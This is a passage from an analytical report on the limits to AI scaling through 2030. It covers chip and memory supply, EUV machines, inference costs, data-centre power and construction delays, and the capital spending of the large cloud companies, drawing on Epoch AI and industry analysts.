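Anthropic's scores suggest a further, smaller acceleration since then. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company's capability score rose by 1.3 points a month. From then until the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, when it reached 169.9, the score rose by 1.8 points a month. Better environments may have contributed, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now runs thousands of them. But Anthropic's pre-training also improved. Its loss stayed at 0.279 throughout the first period and fell to 0.250 in the second, so the faster progress can't all be due to new training tasks.

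## Are there enough chips to train the models and to run them?

Training and inference compete for the same chips, and in 2026 Nvidia couldn't get enough parts to make as many chips as its customers wanted. How long such shortages last depends on how quickly a few manufacturers can increase their output. Some can double it in about a year, but others can't before the end of the decade.

### How companies make AI chips

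Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips. The design work alone takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The companies then send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that builds the processors on wafers (thin round slices of silicon), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast, expensive and made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the processor and the memory in a step called advanced packaging.

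Both the processor and the memory depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them.

The packaging figure below comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to AI training, and the rest from Dylan Patel's March 2026 interview.

| Step | How fast it can expand | Does more money speed it up? |
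| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC planned to more than double it during 2024 | Yes |
| Processor wafers | 2–3 years to build a factory | Only by outbidding makers of phones and PCs |
| Memory wafers | 2 years to build a factory, so little new output before late 2027 | By outbidding phone and PC makers, or buying an existing factory |
| EUV machines | About 70 a year now, just over 100 a year by 2030 | Hardly at all for the next few years |

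Packaging chips was the main limit a few years ago, but it is much simpler than making them. AI companies also got more wafers for a while by taking capacity from other industries. In 2023 Apple used about 90% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, then its most advanced. Nvidia has since become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, so AI companies can take much less additional capacity from other industries.

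More output now requires new factories, which are slow to build partly because they must be extremely clean. Their ventilation replaces all the air every three seconds. Memory makers also started late. They lost money in 2023, stopped building factories, and resumed only several months after prices shot up. Micron avoided part of the wait by buying a factory in Taiwan that made older kinds of chips.

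Production of EUV machines is the hardest to speed up. Each machine costs $300–400 million and contains about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, most of them from the German company Zeiss, where Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people do this work. ASML has more than 10,000 suppliers, and many of them would have to expand too. But ASML and Zeiss haven't tried very hard to expand, because they don't believe demand will grow as much as AI companies say. A large enough commitment today might therefore produce more machines in 2030, though not in 2027.

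Dylan Patel's figures show how much compute the machines allow. One gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips needs about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, or about 2 million with the memory and other parts. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

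A shortage of about $1.2 billion worth of EUV machines can therefore limit the construction of a $50 billion data centre. Dylan Patel expects about 700 of these machines to be in use by 2030. If they made only AI chips, they could produce enough each year to draw 200 gigawatts. By comparison, he expected America to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week, or about 52 gigawatts a year. The machines could supply that much to three companies at once, but not to four.

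### Looking back at Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

Epoch AI asked in 2024 whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each of four possible limits, it projected the supply in 2030 from companies' plans and past growth, then worked out the largest training run that supply would allow. It assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one developer owns 10–40% of the world's AI chips.

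| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) |
| --- | --- |
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The estimate of the data limit starts with the text on the web, about 500 trillion tokens, which was 30 times the largest known training set. Developers get the best results by enlarging the model in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data calls for 30 times the parameters and 900 times the compute. Images, video and AI-generated text could raise the limit further. Latency, or delay, also limits training. Each update to the model has to wait for the previous one to finish, so beyond some point extra chips can't make a run go faster.

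Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times as much compute as it estimates GPT-4 used, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Its median chip estimate allowed for more than that. It assumed that TSMC's most advanced wafer production would grow by 5–20% a year and that about a fifth of those wafers would go to AI chips. One developer could then use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single run, enough for 9 × 10^29 operations. The estimate ranged from 20 million to 400 million H100s, and a run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs only about 20 million.

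Chip production has so far grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30–100% annually, and it finds that performance per chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Together, these rates would multiply compute by 2.1 to 3.2 each year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the actual figure since 2024 is about 2.5.

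Single sites have grown even faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI (2026) expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Reaching 20 million by the end of 2030 would then take a 5.4-fold increase in three years, slower than the recent pace. A developer could also combine several sites.

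Training runs haven't grown as fast as the supply of chips. The largest that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, though developers may have kept larger ones secret. If Colossus 2 ran for 120 days at 40% of its maximum speed, it would perform about 6 × 10^27 operations, 12 times as many. So a shortage of chips doesn't seem to be limiting the size of individual training runs. Developers also use the chips for experiments, RL and serving paying customers. Kaplan's figures show that Anthropic built some of the best models of 2026 with less than 10^26 operations.

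Training compute would have to grow 400-fold from Grok 4 to reach 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030, or about 4.5-fold a year for four years. If the world's AI compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the largest training run would have to use ten times its current share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so developers have some room to increase their share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, well above the growth in chip supply. But a developer can increase its share only so far, and not every company can outgrow the total for long.

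Epoch AI's biggest mistake about chips was to think that packaging and memory would limit production but wafers probably wouldn't. In 2024 Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of the wafers from TSMC's 5-nanometre process. But by May 2026 TSMC was running its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of their planned capacity, according to 虎嗅's *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026).

### Signs of a shortage in 2026

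In 2026, suppliers rationed chips, prices were far above costs, and buyers had money left over, as we would expect if chips were scarce.

Google is the clearest case of a buyer with money but too few chips. Dylan Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC offered perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. Nvidia had ordered earlier and accepted terms that didn't let it cancel. 虎嗅 reports that by May, customers wanted about three times TSMC's advanced capacity and had booked its next, 2-nanometre process until 2028.

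TSMC and ASML haven't used the shortage to raise their prices, though ASML does charge more for better machines. When a supplier keeps its price down, a customer's share of the supply depends more on when it ordered than on how much it would pay.

Memory makers raised prices for some types of ordinary memory by more than 600% in 2025, according to 虎嗅. Dylan Patel's lower figures imply that the 12 gigabytes of memory in an iPhone went from about $50 to $150. HBM, the memory used in AI chips, takes three to four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so AI chips use wafer area that could have made memory for a lot of phones and laptops.

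AI is now the largest market for DRAM, the type of memory that phones, PCs and AI chips all use. 虎嗅 gives forecasts that the smartphone market will shrink by 13% in 2026 and the PC market by 11%. In March, Dylan Patel had predicted a steeper fall in phone sales, from 1.1 billion to 800 million. He expected sales of cheap phones to fall most, because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have thinner margins. His analysts in Asia saw Xiaomi and Oppo halving their volumes of cheap and mid-range phones.

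Chip designers can't get around the HBM shortage by switching to ordinary memory, because the edge of a chip has limited room for connections. Using about 13 millimetres of that edge, one stack of HBM can transfer 2.5 terabytes of data a second. Ordinary memory transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space, about 20 to 40 times less, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

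The rental price of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, shows how scarce compute has become. Dylan Patel calculates that an H100 costs its owner about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the building and electricity. In 2024 it rented for about $2. Newer chips do several times as much work for less than about twice the price, which should have pushed the H100's rent down to about $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. Instead, some AI companies signed contracts for two or three years at up to $2.40 an hour.

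Dylan Patel attributes this to better models. An H100 can produce more text with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4, and the text is worth more. That explains why customers are willing to pay $2.40, but they wouldn't have to if suppliers could make as many new chips as anyone wanted. Competition would then push the rent down to the cost of getting the same work from a newer chip, however valuable the work was. The difference between $2.40 and $1 is therefore a rough measure of the shortage in early 2026. This estimate uses the top of the range and comes from an analyst who sells such data, but Anthropic's expensive short-term compute later in the year also suggests a shortage.

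The chip shortage is likely to last. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, compared with roughly $40 billion the year before, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Most of the 2026 spending won't produce chips for years. 虎嗅 reports that the shortage of advanced processors may start to ease in 2027, and that SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030.

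The supply of chips is growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much TPU compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, May 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. AI companies are adding to that demand themselves. The value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, which is faster than chip factories can increase production.

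### Running agents on better chips

The world's capacity to run agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's compute grew only 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

The two differ because compute measures only how much arithmetic the chips can do. To produce each token, a chip also has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with what the model has read and written so far. Large models are spread over many chips, which also have to exchange data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek served one of its models on groups of 160 chips. If memory or the connections between chips are slow, the processors sit idle.

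Newer chips have improved a lot in memory and communication between chips, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces a measure that includes both. In an extreme example from Dylan Patel, Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 20 times as much work as the older generation that includes the H100 when serving two large Chinese models at 100 tokens a second, although Blackwell chips are only two or three times as fast at arithmetic.

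For the same reason, companies can't simply turn to older factories. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether TSMC's 7-nanometre lines could make up for the shortage of newer ones, Dylan Patel said they might help if demand became desperate. But a chip from those lines would have less computing power, so a model would need more of them, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. It moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks.

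The 4.6-fold growth comes from hardware alone. Developers also find ways to do the same work with smaller models or fewer tokens, which lets each chip serve more customers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that there could soon be up to nearly two billion agents if they all ran on cheap models. But many tasks companies most want to automate need expensive models.

### Is AI too expensive to run?

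Leading models now cost more to use per task, partly because they attempt longer tasks. If the cost were also rising relative to a person's pay for the same work, automation could become unaffordable even as models improved.

Data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suggest that models aren't getting more expensive to run relative to paying people for the same work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model succeeds at it half the time. When a model completes a task of about that length, it typically costs around 3% as much as the person. This share hasn't risen from one leading model to the next, even as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

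A spending cap makes little difference either. If an employer will pay no more than 1/32 of what a person would cost, the time horizon within that budget still doubles about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap.

These figures cover only successful attempts, and a model may succeed mostly at cheap tasks. Counting failures makes some reasoning models look more expensive, but the share still shows no upward trend. The result is similar for the banker's workbook, where Claude Fable 5.1's attempt cost about 2% as much as a human expert's work.

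The philosopher Toby Ord found some evidence in METR's results that the hourly cost of leading models was rising exponentially. He took the budget per task that a model needed to reach its full time horizon and divided it by that horizon. This makes the hourly cost look too high, because the horizon also depends on how well the model does on much longer tasks, which the budget has to cover too. By his method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but when it succeeded at tasks of that length, the median cost was $1.29.

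Ord also argues, without relying on this calculation, that RL improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning (summarised in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, 2026). A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost each time the model is used.

He also thinks that RL itself gives poor returns, based on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. In a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much compute to run the model raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, RL would need 10,000 times as much compute (100 × 100) to match the first gain.

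Epoch AI agrees that extra reasoning is often the cheaper way to solve a problem, but doubts the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and the charts had few data points. Better methods can also change the slope. In a smaller experiment, one RL method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute.

Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million for about the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or 5.2-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost about $1,800 in two years. At tenfold a year, it would cost $500.

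Epoch AI has also published much larger estimates, of 9- to 900-fold a year. In its reply to Ord, it treats that earlier work as weaker evidence, because the work left out reasoning models and because developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Even the lower range may partly reflect small models that do well on tests but are less reliable in practice. Falling prices also help only customers who can wait, not those who want the best model today.

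Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, gives a different reason why running costs may matter little. He argues that, broadly, agents either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. Extra spending on an agent helps a lot at first and then hardly at all.

A firm can get a large benefit from agents while spending little on them. Let *V* be the value it gets from spending *E* on agents. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar adds only one more dollar of value. At that point, *E*/*V* equals the elasticity of value with respect to spending, which is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If that percentage is 0.1%, the firm spends $1 for every $10 of value it gets.

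The workbook results fit this pattern, since Fable 5.1 cost more than 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna but scored only eight points higher. OpenAI's charts for o1 fit it less well, because 100 times the compute quadrupled that model's score. Some tasks lie in between. If an agent normally costs 3% as much as a person, a firm could spend about 30 times as much on it before the person became cheaper.

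Even if AI does each task cheaply, the total work can exceed what the available chips can handle. Suppose AI does the work of 100 million people who cost $50 an hour, at 3% of that price, or $1.50 an hour. If all of that $1.50 went to renting H100s at $2.40 an hour, each hour of human work would take about 0.6 chip-hours. At 2,000 hours per person per year, the work would require about 14 million H100s running day and night. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips of all kinds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and other customers were already using them.

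So companies couldn't have automated that much work in 2025 even if the models had been good enough. With supply growing 2.5-fold a year, they could get enough chips within a few years. Until then, the shortage mostly affects less valuable uses. A firm that saves $48.50 on each hour of work can pay several times today's rent for a chip, but a company running a free chatbot probably can't.

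## Do power supply and construction hold back data centres?

A chip can't run until it is in a finished building with electricity and cooling. The largest new data centres need at least a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt.

A site's size is stated either as IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or as facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads and is 20–50% higher.

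### Building a one-gigawatt site, step by step

A developer starts by finding land and applying for permits. According to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), OpenAI and Oracle found several gigawatt-scale sites within roughly a year. Permits can take days or years. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, which was building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got approval for a 360-megawatt gas plant there six days after applying. In New Jersey, a developer working on a site for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for 400 megawatts of ship engines. If it has to apply for a stricter kind of permit, the process will take years.

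The developer also has to decide whether to use the grid, its own power plant or, as often happens, both. Connecting to the grid can require new transmission lines and new transformers to change the voltage. As connection requests multiplied between 2022 and 2024, the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests.

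Most developers that build their own power plants burn gas. The standard kind is a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to make extra electricity. Simple-cycle plants skip that stage and are quicker to build, but can cost over 50% more. Crusoe, an OpenAI partner, bought 29 turbines based on jet engines. Other OpenAI partners ordered more than 670 piston engines for one site and 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells for another.

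The last steps are construction and fitting out, which means installing the chips, cooling and network. At Abilene, thousands of people worked around the clock, and the first two buildings were running 12 months after their construction began. Epoch AI assumes fitting out takes 150 days once the roof is on, and allows six months for a larger OpenAI site nearby.

| Step | Reported duration |
| --- | --- |
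| Land and permits | Days to years |
| Grid connection | Up to 7 years in Northern Virginia |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 3–4 years (late 2025), or up to 7 (mid-2026) |
| Simple-cycle gas plant | 18–24 months (late 2025) |
| First buildings, including fitting out | 12–18 months |

The two figures for combined-cycle plants come from Epoch AI and Cleanview and may not measure quite the same thing, but both are much longer than the time it takes to put up a building.

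Several of these steps can happen at the same time, so the slowest one determines the finishing date. Suppose a developer began everything in mid-2026 and had its land and permits a year later. Its first buildings could open in the second half of 2028, and simple-cycle turbines would arrive in time. If it needed a combined-cycle plant or a new connection in Northern Virginia, it might wait until 2033. Power therefore determines the finishing date unless the developer can get a quick grid connection or use a type of generator that is available sooner.

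Generating power on site isn't always quicker, though. Amazon began building a grid-powered site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at around the same time as Crusoe started at Abilene. Cleanview's satellite analysis shows that New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when it had five times Abilene's capacity. Abilene's third and fourth buildings were due that month but still weren't running in June. During the site's first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment had taken it offline for days at a time. In April, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November. By November, about two and a half years after construction began, the site had 824 megawatts of IT power, or roughly a gigawatt with cooling, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

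Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has been the fastest builder. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, xAI brought 200 megawatts into use in six months, while its rivals took around 15. It has rented gas turbines while waiting for grid power, and installed some before it had permits.

### How much power will the largest training runs need?

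In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts. It started from the 27 megawatts that Llama 3.1 405B needed. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power required. Chips would become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic would double the work per unit of energy, and runs would last three times as long:

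5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

27 MW × 200 ≈ 6 GW

Epoch AI thought that a single campus could supply 1–5 gigawatts by 2030. A developer that spread a training run over several sites might get 2–45 gigawatts, with a central estimate of 8. Epoch therefore expected power to limit training runs before chips did.

A later forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, predicts that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts. It assumes that each year training compute grows four- to fivefold, chips become up to 40% more efficient, and runs get 10–20% longer. With values from those ranges, power grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 a year, within the forecast's own range of 2.2 to 2.9. The forecast covers only demand, and Epoch AI says it isn't certain that suppliers could provide this much power by 2030.

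Sites are growing fast enough to reach the low end of the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and now stands at 1,246 megawatts, at Colossus 2. If the trend continued, a single site would reach 4 gigawatts in the spring of 2028 and 16 gigawatts around the end of 2029. But developers may not need such large sites. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, so training compute may no longer be growing as fast as the forecast assumes.

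A developer can also split a training run between sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises a design for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Training uses only about a third of AI's electricity. Experiments and inference use the rest, and inference can easily run on many smaller sites, so total power matters more for automation than the size of the largest site.

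### How late were data centres in 2026?

Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, gives figures from Currence, an energy research firm that tracks 777 announced sites of more than 50 megawatts. Developers had planned to open about 16 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. By July, builders were working on only about 5 gigawatts, and the other 11 showed no sign of construction.

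Currence expected 30–50% of the year's capacity to be late. Its own figures suggest a higher share, since 11 gigawatts is 69% of the total and Currence says a site typically takes 12–18 months to build. ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026) reports a milder estimate from the investment bank Jefferies, which found in June that work had begun on half of the American capacity due in 2026. In 2025, more than a quarter of expected capacity was late.

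Company filings also show that construction lags far behind announcements. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) cites the share prospectus of SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer with contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data centres, many of them for OpenAI. SB Energy had started building only a fraction of these data centres, and none was operating. Nscale, a British start-up, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply compute to Anthropic. Nscale warns in its filing that Anthropic may be able to leave the contract without liability if Nscale delivers late.

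Part of the problem is a lack of experienced people. Bryant reports that top electricians earn $750,000 a year, and that companies which have never built a data centre account for almost half of planned American capacity. (Crusoe had never built a large one before Abilene, where it finished the first two buildings in record time and then fell behind.)

Local opposition has stopped some projects and delayed others. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt site for OpenAI. Oracle, its future tenant, later issued a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside a company's control excuse a delay. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) relays reports that Google halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and that permit delays threaten a Microsoft site in Michigan. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI's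 partners plan a small site, has banned future data centres. In November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local data-centre measures, by CNBC's count, and went against the industry in nearly all.

A cancelled plan doesn't always mean lost capacity. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March, and Microsoft took over the 900-megawatt site. Developers have also announced far more capacity than AI companies are likely to need soon, about 190 gigawatts since 2024 by Currence's count. The Week cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. Half of 190 gigawatts would be 95, close to the 100 that Epoch AI treats as an aggressive assumption for American AI in 2030. Delays matter more over the next year or two, when a company can't easily replace a site it was counting on.

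If buildings and power were already the tightest limit, chips should be piling up unused. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has described this problem. In *AI's bottleneck is power*, ruima quotes him as saying that "we're short on power" is a more accurate description than being short of chips. Bryant relays Morgan Stanley's forecast that, through 2028, American developers will have about a third less electricity than they would need to run all the chips the bank expects to be sold.

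There is little public evidence of large stocks of idle chips. Amazon typically buys its servers only a few months before a building opens, and Nvidia still had more orders in 2026 than it could fill. The high rent for H100s doesn't show whether chips or power is scarcer, because a shortage of either new chips or places to plug them in would make a working chip more valuable. Chips and power were probably both scarce in 2026. If chip production grows as planned, power could become the tighter limit in the next two years.

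### Can companies simply pay more for power?

In December 2025, Epoch AI made the strongest case that power would not hold data centres back for long, arguing that shortages would delay them by months rather than years. American power capacity had stagnated for four decades, but real electricity prices had stayed roughly flat over the last two, which suggests that the country didn't need much more power. Even supplying AI with 100 gigawatts by 2030 would require total capacity to grow by only 2–3% a year, a rate last seen in the 1980s.

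Epoch AI expected most of the new power to come from three sources:

- Gas. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, planned to produce more than 200 gigawatts of turbines by 2030. A grid planner can count on about 80% of gas capacity at times of peak demand.
- Solar. At the 2024 pace of 40 gigawatts a year, the United States would add 200 gigawatts in five years. Epoch AI counts that as only 40 gigawatts for data centres, but adding batteries could help. Two gigawatts of panels need about as much land as Manhattan.
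- Flexible demand. Utilities build the grid for the hottest afternoons, so it has spare capacity most of the time. One study found that if data centres cut their electricity use by 0.25% over a year, by running at reduced power for about 85 hours, the existing grid could support 76 gigawatts of them.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the last figure may be too optimistic, because nobody has tried this on such a scale. Google has agreed to do this in Indiana and Tennessee.

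All of this may cost more than ordinary grid power, but AI companies can afford it because they spend roughly ten times as much on chips as on power. Abilene shows what that means. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $31.2 billion and had projected its full size at 1.2 gigawatts including cooling. It also says that data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average. Suppose the owner writes off the site over five years and pays $80 per megawatt-hour for electricity, an assumed price:

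Capital: $31.2 billion / 5 = $6.24 billion a year

Electricity: 1,200 MW × 70% × 8,760 hours × $80 ≈ $0.59 billion a year

Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by 9%, from $6.83 billion to $7.42 billion, and tripling it would raise the total by 17%. The site has the computing power of about a million H100s, so doubling the price adds about 7 cents an hour per H100, while some AI companies have paid up to $2.40 an hour to rent one. If the finished site stood idle for a year, the owner would lose $6.24 billion of its value, more than it would spend on electricity in ten years. A company that has already installed its chips should therefore pay almost any realistic price for power.

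For companies that build their own plants, power is a larger part of the cost. Cleanview reports that an empty building with a power connection usually costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt, whereas Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. If the plants account for the whole difference, they add $8–10 billion per gigawatt. The turbines themselves should cost far less. In late 2025, Utility Dive reported an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for American gas turbine orders, or $2.5 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe probably also paid extra for speed and backup equipment. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power the chips to cost around 40% as much as the chips by 2030.

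OpenAI's partners are building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation despite these costs, but they still have to get the equipment delivered and the plants approved.

### What can't money buy quickly?

Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that GE Vernova was taking reservations for turbines to be delivered in 2031. The company planned to make 20 gigawatts of turbines a year from 2026 and 24 from 2028, or about 112 gigawatts from 2026 to 2030, slightly less than its 116-gigawatt backlog. A data centre developer that wants one of its turbines before 2031 may therefore have to buy another customer's place in the queue.

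Epoch AI expected AI companies to outbid other buyers for gas turbines. As with outbidding Apple for wafers, this works only while there are other buyers to outbid, and AI already made up 65% of Siemens' most recent orders. In 2024, American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'. If the same shares of their planned turbines went to the United States, the country would get about 70 gigawatts by 2030 for all uses, of which planners could count on less than 60. Other manufacturers would add to that, but to get most of AI's 100 gigawatts from gas, AI companies would still have to take turbines from other countries and industries.

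Gas turbine prices have risen, and Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*, reported in October that buyers were reserving factory slots years ahead. Manufacturers have responded cautiously to this incentive to expand, partly because many lost money when a gas boom collapsed in the early 2000s. In late 2025, GE Vernova's chief executive saw no reason yet to go beyond 20 gigawatts a year, although the company soon had a target of 24. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains that factories for turbines, transformers and switchgear take decades to pay for themselves, so at normal profit margins they make sense only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A buyer could offer enough to cover the cost sooner, but would still have to wait for the factory to be built.

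Substitutes for large turbines can also have long waits. Crusoe chose jet-engine turbines to avoid the queue for larger ones, but lead times for jet-engine turbines then grew as other developers did the same. Piston engines and fuel cells are now in demand too, and nobody has proved such equipment at gigawatt scale. Bloom, which supplies Project Jupiter, made fuel cells that typically powered sites of a few megawatts before the AI boom.

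A country can have enough power stations and still lack power at a particular site. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* finds that planned American generation looks sufficient on paper, although data centres may take nearly half of the new capacity. It says that generation isn't the critical bottleneck. A company can build its own plant to avoid waiting for a power line, but it then needs a gas pipeline and an air permit. Even if the company pays for lawyers and higher local taxes, a regulator or a town may still refuse the project.

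Flexible demand avoids much of this because it uses power lines and plants that already exist, but utilities and data centre owners still have to agree on who cuts back and when. PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed a scheme that it could make compulsory if too few data centres volunteered. Data centre companies objected that other customers faced no such obligation, and utilities questioned whether PJM had the authority to impose it.

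Epoch AI is probably right that the price of power won't stop AI companies from expanding, but its estimate that shortages will delay them by only months looks optimistic for sites that still lack a grid connection or turbines. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that five OpenAI sites would be finished at the end of 2028, about three years after work began. Two will use the grid, and the other three will generate their own power. If these dates hold, generating power on site will have given OpenAI more places to build without noticeably speeding up construction at any of them.

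### China and the Gulf

China builds power plants much faster than the United States, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used this to argue that China will win the AI race. But China has too few good chips to use that advantage fully. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese chips also use more electricity per token. Extra power would help American companies more than Chinese ones, which would gain more from better chips.

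The Gulf's main problem in 2026 was security. In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, probably wouldn't derail the global expansion of AI compute. But it thought the crisis could slow data centre construction and disrupt the flow of Gulf money into AI, including investment in projects in other countries.

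## Does the money run out before the chips and sites do?

Somebody has to pay for a data centre before it earns anything. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon pay with profits from their existing businesses and with borrowed money. The smaller firms that build data centres for them also borrow. Investors buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend most of the money on renting compute. Eventually, customers' payments for AI services have to cover all of this.

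### What the cloud companies can pay themselves

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

Free cash flow shows whether a company can afford this. It is the cash that a business brings in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. 央广网 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives the latest quarterly figures:

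| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Cloud revenue growth over a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | $220bn | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn | 103% |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn | earns from adverts instead |
| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | $170bn | 48% |

Together the four spent about $210 billion and were $26 billion short, so their businesses must have brought in roughly $184 billion, or seven-eighths of what they spent. This is approximate because the companies define capital spending differently and Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine.

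Sites, rather than money, limited spending by Microsoft, the richest buyer. It spent about $45 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity it had ordered.

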